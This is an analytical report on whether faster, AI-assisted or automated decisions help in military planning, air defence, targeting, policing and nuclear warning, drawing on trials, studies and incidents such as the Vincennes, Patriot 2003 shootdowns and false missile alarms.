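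DASH-3 was also a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. Ohlund's team saw no "hallucinations", meaning false or irrelevant output, but one participant described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point.

The published times are not entirely consistent. Ohlund said the tools were up to 90 per cent faster, which would reduce 19 minutes to nearly two, but the published time is less than one minute. The difference hardly matters to a commander, but independent analysts would need the underlying data to explain it.

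Even so, the unfamiliar problems were a reasonable test, since officers in a real crisis may also face problems they have never practised. Software that retains every detail of a briefing could be most useful then. Its plans would also be hardest to check, because a crew that doesn't know how a jammer works can't easily tell whether a plan uses it correctly.

### Two trials in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. It linked the three functions from the earlier trials, so one company's list of possible actions could feed into another's choice of weapons and a third's plan. Six companies and a military software team took part, and Space Force personnel worked alongside Air Force crews.

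The most specific result is one officer's recollection in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, the official account carried by EIN Presswire. Captain Adam Sochia recalled that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the tool, the team completed five or six in about the same time, or one every 8 to 12 minutes.

This is a far smaller gain than in DASH-2, but it may be a better guide to what a crew would experience. Sochia was describing finished taskings, including his team's own work, whereas the eight seconds in DASH-2 covered only the software's. His team had also had a week's practice, and the developers had changed the tools in response to the crews' comments, so the software may not account for all of the gain. The organisers reported that the number and quality of plans both rose during the second week, but published no measure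 of either. In July, Host (2026) reported in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that analysis of the data was still under way.

The Air Force announced the results of another DASH trial in September 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured each run, with and without the companies' tools, and immediately showed crews and developers the results. However, the official account gives no times, error rates or number of runs. The scenarios became more realistic in one respect, because the rules of engagement could change while a crew was working.

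### From a recommendation to an authorised action

The DASH and MASH figures cover how quickly people or software produced answers, but not how long a commander took to approve one or how long a unit then took to carry it out. In the Air Force's scheme, generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step took 19 minutes and they ran one after another, the sequence would last just over four hours. Cutting one step to under a minute would save about 7 per cent of that time, because the other 12 would still take 19 minutes each.

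The Army's Project Convergence test measured more of the sequence, from sensor to shooter, but only for a single engagement. Armed forces already use similar tools in war, where approval and communications can cause much of the delay.

The Air Force has also not reported how many crews took part in each DASH trial, how many plans the judges scored or how serious the errors were. A plan that wastes fuel and a plan that bombs the wrong building would both count as not viable. The official accounts do not describe an opponent who could deceive the software or respond to a crew's plan. Ohlund has said that the September experiment focused on game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others do, and that future ones will too. The results of a sound test would need to include how the opponent behaved as well as how fast the crew was.

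### Modelled times for missile defence

A model can cover every step from detection to interception, but it needs times as inputs. Jones and colleagues' missile-defence simulation divides the response into 17 decisions, and they calculated the time available by dividing distance by speed. If a missile travels 206 kilometres a minute, a ship's radar that detects it 310 kilometres away leaves about a minute and a half to respond. An early-warning radar with a range of 4,828 kilometres would leave more than 23 minutes.

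Their 9.72-minute scenario pairs that early-warning radar with the Chinese DF-21D missile. The time is consistent with a missile range of 2,000 kilometres, but their table of threats gives the DF-21D a range of 12,000. The larger number is probably a mistake, but the result depends heavily on such inputs. A range of 12,000 kilometres would have given the defenders over 23 minutes. The cautious arrangement that failed in all 1,000 runs would have needed at most about 22 minutes on average, even if its five least automated decisions took as long as they would for unaided people.

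The team also found that observing the threat affected the total time more than orienting, deciding or acting did, and concluded that observation was a prime candidate for automation. But the team had assigned the same amount of time to each of the 17 decisions, and seven of them were part of observation. The finding follows from that count, so it is not evidence of where real crews are slow.

The model probably also underestimates delays outside the 17 decisions. It assumes that each message takes a quarter of a second and that a weapon fires within one second of the order. Even with these assumptions, the defence could stop the fastest missile only if automation cut decision times by about 97 per cent. A slow radio link or a call to a higher headquarters would use up the margin.

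Jones and colleagues recommend replacing their assumed times with measurements from real crews. The DASH trials can't supply these, because planning an air strike is a different task from intercepting a missile.

### Fewer people or less time

A Georgetown University study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reported that about 20 people using AI could do targeting work that once took about 2,000. This claim is about staffing and doesn't establish that the corps responds a hundred times faster. If 2,000 people used to finish a list of targets in an hour, and 20 people with software also take an hour, staff hours fall from 2,000 to 20 but the response time stays the same.

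A smaller staff might still be faster, since fewer people have to pass information to one another. To find out, researchers would have to time the same targeting task from first detection to approved strike under both arrangements.

A smaller staff also has less time to check targets. Suppose 240 proposed targets each need five minutes of human attention, or 20 hours of work. A staff of 2,000 could do this in an hour using 1 per cent of its time, while a staff of 20 would need the whole hour. If the commander wanted answers within half an hour, the staff of 20 would leave half the targets unchecked.

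### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Police emergency systems record when a call arrives, when a dispatcher assigns an officer and when the officer reports reaching the scene. Researchers can use these times to measure the whole response and to see whether responding faster to one kind of report delays responses to others.

ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and streetlights to detect possible gunfire and software to classify and locate it. A company employee reviews the recording before police receive an alert. A summary from the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, lists faster police responses to gunfire among the system's effects.

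In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) studied how gunfire sensors affected police response times to other emergencies in Chicago. The city installed the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Using records from 2016 to 2022, the researchers compared changes in response times between districts with and without sensors. They looked mainly at the most urgent emergency calls from the public. The officers who answer these calls also respond to the gunfire alerts.

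After the sensors arrived, dispatchers took about a minute longer to find an available officer, an increase of 23 per cent. Officers took 13 per cent longer to reach the scene. Topper and Ferrazares round this delay to two minutes, but 13 per cent of the average 13-minute response is closer to one minute and 40 seconds. The chance that a call led to an arrest fell by 9 per cent. Only about 3 per cent of calls led to an arrest, so this is roughly one fewer arrest for every 370 calls.

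The likely cause is the number of alerts. Chicago police responded to about 70 a day, and each occupied three or four officers for around 20 minutes. Together they took up some 75 officer hours a day. On days when a district had fewer officers than usual, the sensors increased dispatch times by 27 per cent, compared with 14 per cent on better-staffed days. This is the same problem as the queue of alerts waiting for one air defence officer, except that the police had to send people to every alert.

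Each additional alert in a district lengthened that day's average dispatch time by about six seconds. At the average of six alerts a day, this comes to 36 seconds, only about half of the estimated one-minute delay. The delay may grow more than proportionally on days with many alerts, or something else may have contributed. Chicago opened police support centres with new software around the same time. Topper and Ferrazares found similar estimates when they allowed for these centres, but they can't rule out every other change. The dispatch figures are more reliable than the arrival figures, because about 45 per cent of arrival times are missing.

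A reduction in gun violence might have justified the extra work, but the researchers found no significant change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or the number of victims.

Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024, which allowed a test of the effect of removing them. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that urgent responses became 4.2 minutes faster on average in areas that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. SoundThinking, which makes the system, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis has no peer review or published method and ignores the season. The company has a commercial interest, and comparing areas with and without sensors removes seasonal changes that affect both equally. But areas with more violence may also have larger seasonal swings, and the missing method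 is a serious weakness, so the earlier study is better evidence.

A military headquarters could avoid some of the delays seen in Chicago by letting software dismiss weak alerts, at the risk of missing a real attack. It could also keep enough staff to handle the extra reports. Chicago's delays were smaller on well-staffed days, which is a reason to be careful about using faster software to cut the staff who respond to its alerts.

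## Air defence and targeting in war

In combat, the attacker largely decides how much time a defender has. When the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf in 1988, it most feared Iran's Silkworm missile, which a crew on the coast could launch at a few minutes' notice and which reached its target in seconds. A ballistic missile may take several minutes to arrive, but the defenders have to use that time to track it, predict its path and launch an interceptor at the right moment.

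Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) conclude in *The Human Side of Automation* that air defenders have no alternative to automation because missile attacks are so fast and complex. In both wars against Iraq, US crews used the Patriot system in its fully automatic mode to defend against ballistic missiles. How many missiles it stopped in 1991 is still disputed, but the record from 2003 is clearer.

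The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected in 2003. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth engagement probably succeeded too. These missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991, which made them easier targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the US Army has not fully explained why Patriot failed to target several other missiles that Iraq fired at US forces and Kuwait.

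### The April 2024 attack on Israel

Iran's attack on Israel on the night of 13 April 2024 is a useful test of the argument that a successful defence makes retaliation less likely. Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles in reply to an Israeli strike on its consulate in Damascus. Israel, helped by the United States, Britain, France and Jordan, shot down nearly all of them (99 per cent, according to the Israeli military). A few missiles hit an airbase but did not put it out of action, and falling debris badly injured a girl.

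President Biden urged Israel to treat the defence as a victory. Israel still retaliated six days later, but with a small strike near the Iranian city of Isfahan that Iran played down. On 1 October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, and more of them got through. Israel's response that month was much larger.

This contrast fits the argument, but the April and October attacks differed in more than the damage they caused. Iran had signalled the April attack in advance and relied partly on drones that took hours to arrive. By October, Israel was also fighting Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and Iran had attacked Israel directly twice. Good defences can make a government more willing to strike, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Israel launched a far larger attack on Iran in June 2025, so any restraint that the April interceptions encouraged did not last.

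The April attack is weaker evidence for the value of fast threat assessment than for that of air defence in general. Israel and its partners had hours of warning, so they could position fighters and ships before the drones arrived. Automated tracking mattered most against the ballistic missiles, which took only about 12 minutes to arrive.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The distances and altitudes in the table come from the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

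| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude in feet | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code, and others hear "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
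| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Captain Will Rogers decides to wait |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, an operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |

The radar was accurate throughout, and the ship's main system recorded only the civilian IFF code. The military code probably came from a different aircraft that was still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had aimed a separate IFF device at the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Unusual atmospheric conditions let the device pick up signals from farther away than normal.

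The crew classified the airliner as a fighter themselves, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. They then fitted later data to that judgement, as the officers in Liebhaber and Feher's studies did. The investigators thought that the operator who reported a descent might have mistaken the airliner's decreasing distance for its altitude, or unconsciously distorted the data under stress.

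The display made this mistake harder to notice. The large screens in front of Captain Rogers could not show changes in altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small read-out. Rogers's main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on his own console but did not check it. Rogers had given him several jobs at once, and the officer who should have provided a second check was inexperienced.

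Reused track numbers may have added to the confusion. The airliner had briefly carried the number 4474 before the system switched it to another. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although it was flying at about 380. They may have been recalling the other aircraft's speed, but the inquiry put more weight on stress.

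The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably hadn't been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The investigating officer concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system.

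Events on a nearby frigate, the Sides, count against Crowe's view. Its captain saw that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it harmless, partly because it was emitting no hostile radar signals. But the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, so he had less to lose if he was wrong.

A little more time would probably not have saved the airliner. Rogers gained about a minute and a half by waiting at 20 miles, but the information he received in that time was worse than before. Someone needed to spend a few seconds reading the correct altitude aloud. Several more minutes might have helped, because the airliner would have kept climbing and passed the ship. But if the aircraft had been an attacker, the ship might have lost its chance to stop it.

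### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot cases, the first error came from the computer. On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery shot it down, killing both crew members.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the radar tracked the aircraft correctly, but the computer used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the aircrew could not see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still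 on its way from the United States, so its crew had little information about other aircraft nearby.

The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol coming straight at them on the radar screen. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised little with false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British board listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors. The board's explanation is more convincing, because the same IFF failure would have been less dangerous with narrower criteria or a better-informed crew.

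More time would probably have prevented this shootdown. The British board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, far longer than the ten seconds or less that ARI gives for a Patriot shootdown that year. ARI's figure may cover only the last part of the engagement. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. Criteria that matched Iraq's actual weapons would have reduced the risk to aircraft without delaying the crew's response.

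After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed.

In April 2003 electromagnetic interference made a US Patriot system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired at once. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and shot it down, killing the pilot.

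Here the sensor data were wrong, so the classification was wrong too. The pause gave commanders time to check, but a single order ended it before anyone had identified the target. An Army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers that conclusion hindsight, because crews had learned to trust the system. A longer pause would have helped only if the officer had used it to question the track and had known what "ready" would do.

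The shootdowns look rare or common depending on the comparison. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of 11 engagements by US units. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with some 60 batteries operating, there could have been millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With that many opportunities, even very reliable classification would have produced some errors.

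The Board considered the largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to conditions in which many friendly aircraft were flying. Earlier tests had revealed classification errors, but Hawley found that operators' training did not cover them. An Army general later asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

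After the second shootdown, the US Air Force required Patriot crews to get its approval for every shot. Hawley points out that getting approval could easily take too long when a ballistic missile was coming. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never tested in that situation.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran had just fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. A mobile missile unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

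The final report of Iran's civil aviation authority, published in 2021, found that the crew had moved the air defence unit and failed to realign its radar, which left bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore appeared to be approaching the city from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the command centre. He fired without permission about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft, and fired again half a minute later.

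The radar had detected a real aircraft, but the misalignment made its path look threatening on the screen. According to the report, the operator decided that the aircraft was hostile, not an automatic classification system. Iran was investigating its own forces, so outsiders could not fully test this account. A Canadian government team also found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open.

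More time would probably have helped if the operator had used it to reach his commanders, who could have compared the target with civilian departures, but much less if he had only kept watching the same misaligned radar. Iran could also have avoided the danger by grounding airliners before its missile attack, when it was not under time pressure.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Hours earlier, American forces had attacked the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more anti-ship missiles.

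Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps that commanders recognised too late to stop USS Gettysburg from shooting down a Navy jet. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the jet's two crew members saw a missile turn towards them and ejected. About a minute later, a second missile headed for another jet. Its pilot accelerated and had a hand on the ejection handle when the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

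Several sources of information were unreliable that night. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had equipment problems. Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had repeatedly failed. The IFF system was not working, and the people on watch did not know. The Navy later found a related IFF fault across its surface fleet and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

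The published findings leave it unclear whether software or a person first identified the jets as missiles, so nobody can safely call this a machine classification error. They do show that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had no part in planning the attack on Yemen. The Navy's statement, which Janes reported, listed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

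Investigators blamed the captain because information available to him showed that the decision to shoot was wrong. They also found that his team could not help him regain his understanding of the situation. A short delay might have saved the first jet if the crew had used it to ask the carrier which aircraft were landing, but it might have changed nothing if they had kept watching an IFF picture they did not know was faulty. A real anti-ship missile could also have reached the carrier during the delay.

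### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

Incoming aircraft and missiles force air defenders to act quickly, but an attacker can often choose when to strike. During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could cut work that had taken hours or even days to seconds. His remark appears in CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary by two academics. Cooper was describing how staff sift through data, so his figure doesn't measure the time from finding a target to striking it.

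Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that the Maven Smart System helped generate and prioritise targets. The American software company Palantir built the system, which ran Anthropic's language model Claude. Summers writes that the pace would have been inconceivable even five years earlier. To calculate the effect on the number of errors, analysts would also need to know how many targets the system proposed, how many of those targets people rejected, and how often the rest were wrong.

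On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in southern Iran and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. The CNA commentary discusses the strike while warning about AI, but it cites no inquiry that attributes the error to an AI system. American forces used AI tools during the campaign, but that does not show that software chose the school. Outdated intelligence, a faulty weapon or a human mistake could have had the same result. The commentary also criticises the Trump administration for sidelining military lawyers and dismantling programmes to protect civilians, which could make mistakes more likely however quickly decisions are made.

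Investigators may struggle to separate these causes. According to CNA, a US official acknowledged that strikes in February 2024, one of which killed a 20-year-old student, had used AI targeting. The military now says it has no way of knowing whether it used AI in specific strikes. By contrast, investigators could reconstruct much of the Vincennes case because the ship's computers recorded what its sensors detected and which buttons operators pressed.

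In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer, writes that if software shows a commander only one building as a target, the commander may never learn about the alternatives it filtered out. This error could be hard to find even in a complete record of the commander's screen. Talbert distinguishes it from automation bias, and he classes the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias because the crews could see the alternatives. The Tornado case fits that distinction poorly, because missing communications equipment kept much of the relevant information from the crew.

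Talbert accepts that missile defence may have to run at machine speed, but wants to deliberately slow strikes that could cause escalation. Among other measures, he suggests having one person find a target and another approve the attack, and requiring a one-sentence reason for each strike. He would also hide the system's confidence figure until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. This would reduce the influence of a misleading figure, but it would also prevent analysts from using an accurate one to decide which cases to check first.

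Some of the work before a strike may be hard to speed up. Summers explains that in British practice a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still anger a country whose help is needed to end the war.

### Gaps in the wartime record

Armed forces investigate a shootdown when people die or an expensive aircraft is lost, but they seldom publish reports of near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot nearly hit friendly aircraft in 1991. The second Super Hornet's escape became public through an investigation of the first jet's loss. Published inquiries can also be incomplete, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot remains classified.

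Cases in which caution worked are even easier to overlook. The day before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the cruiser Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 without firing. A month earlier, an American frigate's crew had chosen to warn a British Airways flight instead of shooting, but the turn they ordered nearly caused it to collide with another airliner. Both incidents appear in the Vincennes inquiry only as background.

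Inquiries can also make ordinary behaviour look unusually reckless. Investigators criticised Patriot crews for trusting an automatic system too much, but the same trust probably contributed to the nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles. To learn whether that trust did more harm than good, researchers would need to examine how crews behaved when nothing went wrong. Armed forces, meanwhile, have an interest in reporting successful interceptions, which outsiders can't always verify.

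These shootdowns are especially weak evidence about the risk of escalation. The Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns hit friendly aircraft, so no enemy had a reason to retaliate. Most of the people on Flight 752 were Iranians or Canadians, and neither Canada nor Ukraine was in a military confrontation with Iran. Only the Vincennes shootdown killed large numbers of an opponent's citizens, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later. One case cannot show how a stronger or less exhausted opponent would respond.

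## False warnings of nuclear attack

A government warned of a nuclear attack has to decide whether to fire hundreds of missiles, and may have little more time than an air defence crew deciding whether to fire one or two. Several such warnings have proved false, and declassified American records show how officers discovered the errors.

### From launch to decision

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine close to the coast can arrive much sooner. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explained to the US Senate how the American system would detect both. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. Because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects,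 a single fault or natural event is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. This safeguard is called dual phenomenology. In 1960, before the satellites existed, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives warning times of 25 to 30 minutes for satellites and about 15 minutes for the early northern radars. For an attack by land-based missiles, the radar check would therefore come some 10 to 15 minutes after the satellite alarm. If sending the order and launching took five minutes (an assumed figure), the president would have at most ten minutes to decide after the radar report, minus the time officers spent assessing it. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated three to seven minutes.

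Submarine-launched missiles leave even less time to respond. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, that a radar had detected such a missile off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

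American officers assessed alarms in up to three stages. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers discussed the data. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and started measures to protect bombers and command posts. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, nearly two a week, about possible threats to North America. Officers called four threat assessment conferences in that time and had never called a missile attack conference. Because any given alarm was so unlikely to be a real attack, the conferences served mainly to dismiss false alarms.

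Warning time matters most to a government that plans to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. It must decide within half an hour, and it can't call the missiles back. This option may deter an attack on its missile silos, because the silos might be empty when the warheads arrive. But Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, thought its adoption in the late 1970s had weakened earlier safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

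### Test data on live screens, 1979

The table summarises four of the best-known false alarms.

| Alarm | Reported attack | Contrary evidence | Time to judge it false | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Under six minutes | Officers in a threat assessment conference |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | Two submarine missiles, then changing numbers | Sensors detected nothing, and command posts' screens disagreed | A few minutes | Duty officers, then NORAD's commander |
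| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Five land-based missiles | The attack was implausibly small, and radars had detected nothing | About five minutes | Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | One missile, possibly from a submarine | Its path led away from Russia | Several minutes | Military commanders, with President Boris Yeltsin alerted |

The 1979 alarm began when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of what followed. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies. They could do this because some sensors sent them data directly as well as through NORAD's computers. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars showed no submarine-launched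 missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching.

According to Brown, the conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident there was no attack. The first figure may refer to the conference's judgement and the second to NORAD's formal assessment.

Accounts also differ on how US forces reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but he was writing within two weeks of the event to a president who could check his account. He admitted that fighters had taken off, and that the president's airborne command post had taken off without Carter on board.

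Engineers were testing software on NORAD's computers when the simulated attack moved to the live display. Press reports mistakenly blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused the money. The separate test facility built afterwards cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

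The alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". After the alarms of the following June, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, starting a chain reaction. A US defence official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen.

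### A faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. NORAD told SAC it had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty officer still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after that the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

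NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the altered messages, because they had no display of what their system was transmitting.

Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and the command posts were receiving different figures. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD confirmed there was no attack.

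Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. Some bomber crews started their engines again. According to GAO, this alarm led to another threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says it did not lead to one, as do the senators.

The most famous story about these alarms probably dates from June 1980. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Brzezinski was woken at 3 a.m. and told of 250 missiles, then 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits the hour of the alarm, and the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200, though not 250. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski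 was preparing to recommend retaliation when the command posts already had strong reasons to doubt the figure he had been given.

The senators concluded that the United States had not been at all close to starting a nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements are reasonable. Starting a bomber's engines is many steps short of a nuclear attack, but a wave of bombers taking off might have alarmed Moscow.

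### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The 1983 alarm is less well documented, and much of the story comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later. He was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites when its computers reported one American launch, then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, before ground radars could have detected real missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

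Petrov reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. But he later said he had been only about half sure. Soviet leaders were unusually fearful of an attack that year. A speech by Yuri Andropov, published by the National Security Archive (2018), shows that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. An officer who shared that fear might have believed the warning.

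In 1995 Russian radar detected a real launch, but it was a research rocket that scientists had fired from Norway to study the northern lights. On radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) lists the activation of President Boris Yeltsin's mobile command system among the consequences. Officers tracked the rocket until they could see that it was not heading for Russia. How seriously Yeltsin considered retaliation is uncertain, because the best-known evidence is his own remark that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

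American officers had faced a similar problem on 15 March 1980, when a Soviet submarine launched four missiles in an exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor would only have confirmed that launch, but officers needed to know where the missile was heading before they could rule out an attack.

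### Which steps would benefit from speed

Comparing sensor data faster could have shortened the two American alarms. The conflicting data were already available, so software could have flagged the mismatch within seconds. After June 1980, NORAD added programs that checked its outgoing messages against the original data. In 1995, a launch notice on the operators' screens would have helped, and a faster calculation of the rocket's path might have helped too.

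The 1983 alarm was different because no software could have enabled the radars to detect missiles beyond the horizon. SAC's direct data also would not have exposed a satellite error like the one Petrov faced, because they came from the same satellites that NORAD used. The data could reveal a fault in NORAD's computers but not in the satellites.

Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data. A faster route from alarm to action would have removed the chance to make that comparison. The old rule was defensible for starting bomber engines, which a crew can switch off again, but if it had applied to launching missiles, a false alarm from a faulty chip would have started a war.

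Checks can also delay a response to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers busy tracing stray data would recognise a real attack that followed it. An enemy might create such confusion deliberately, so software that quickly identified the faulty component would be useful even if it had no part in the decision to retaliate.

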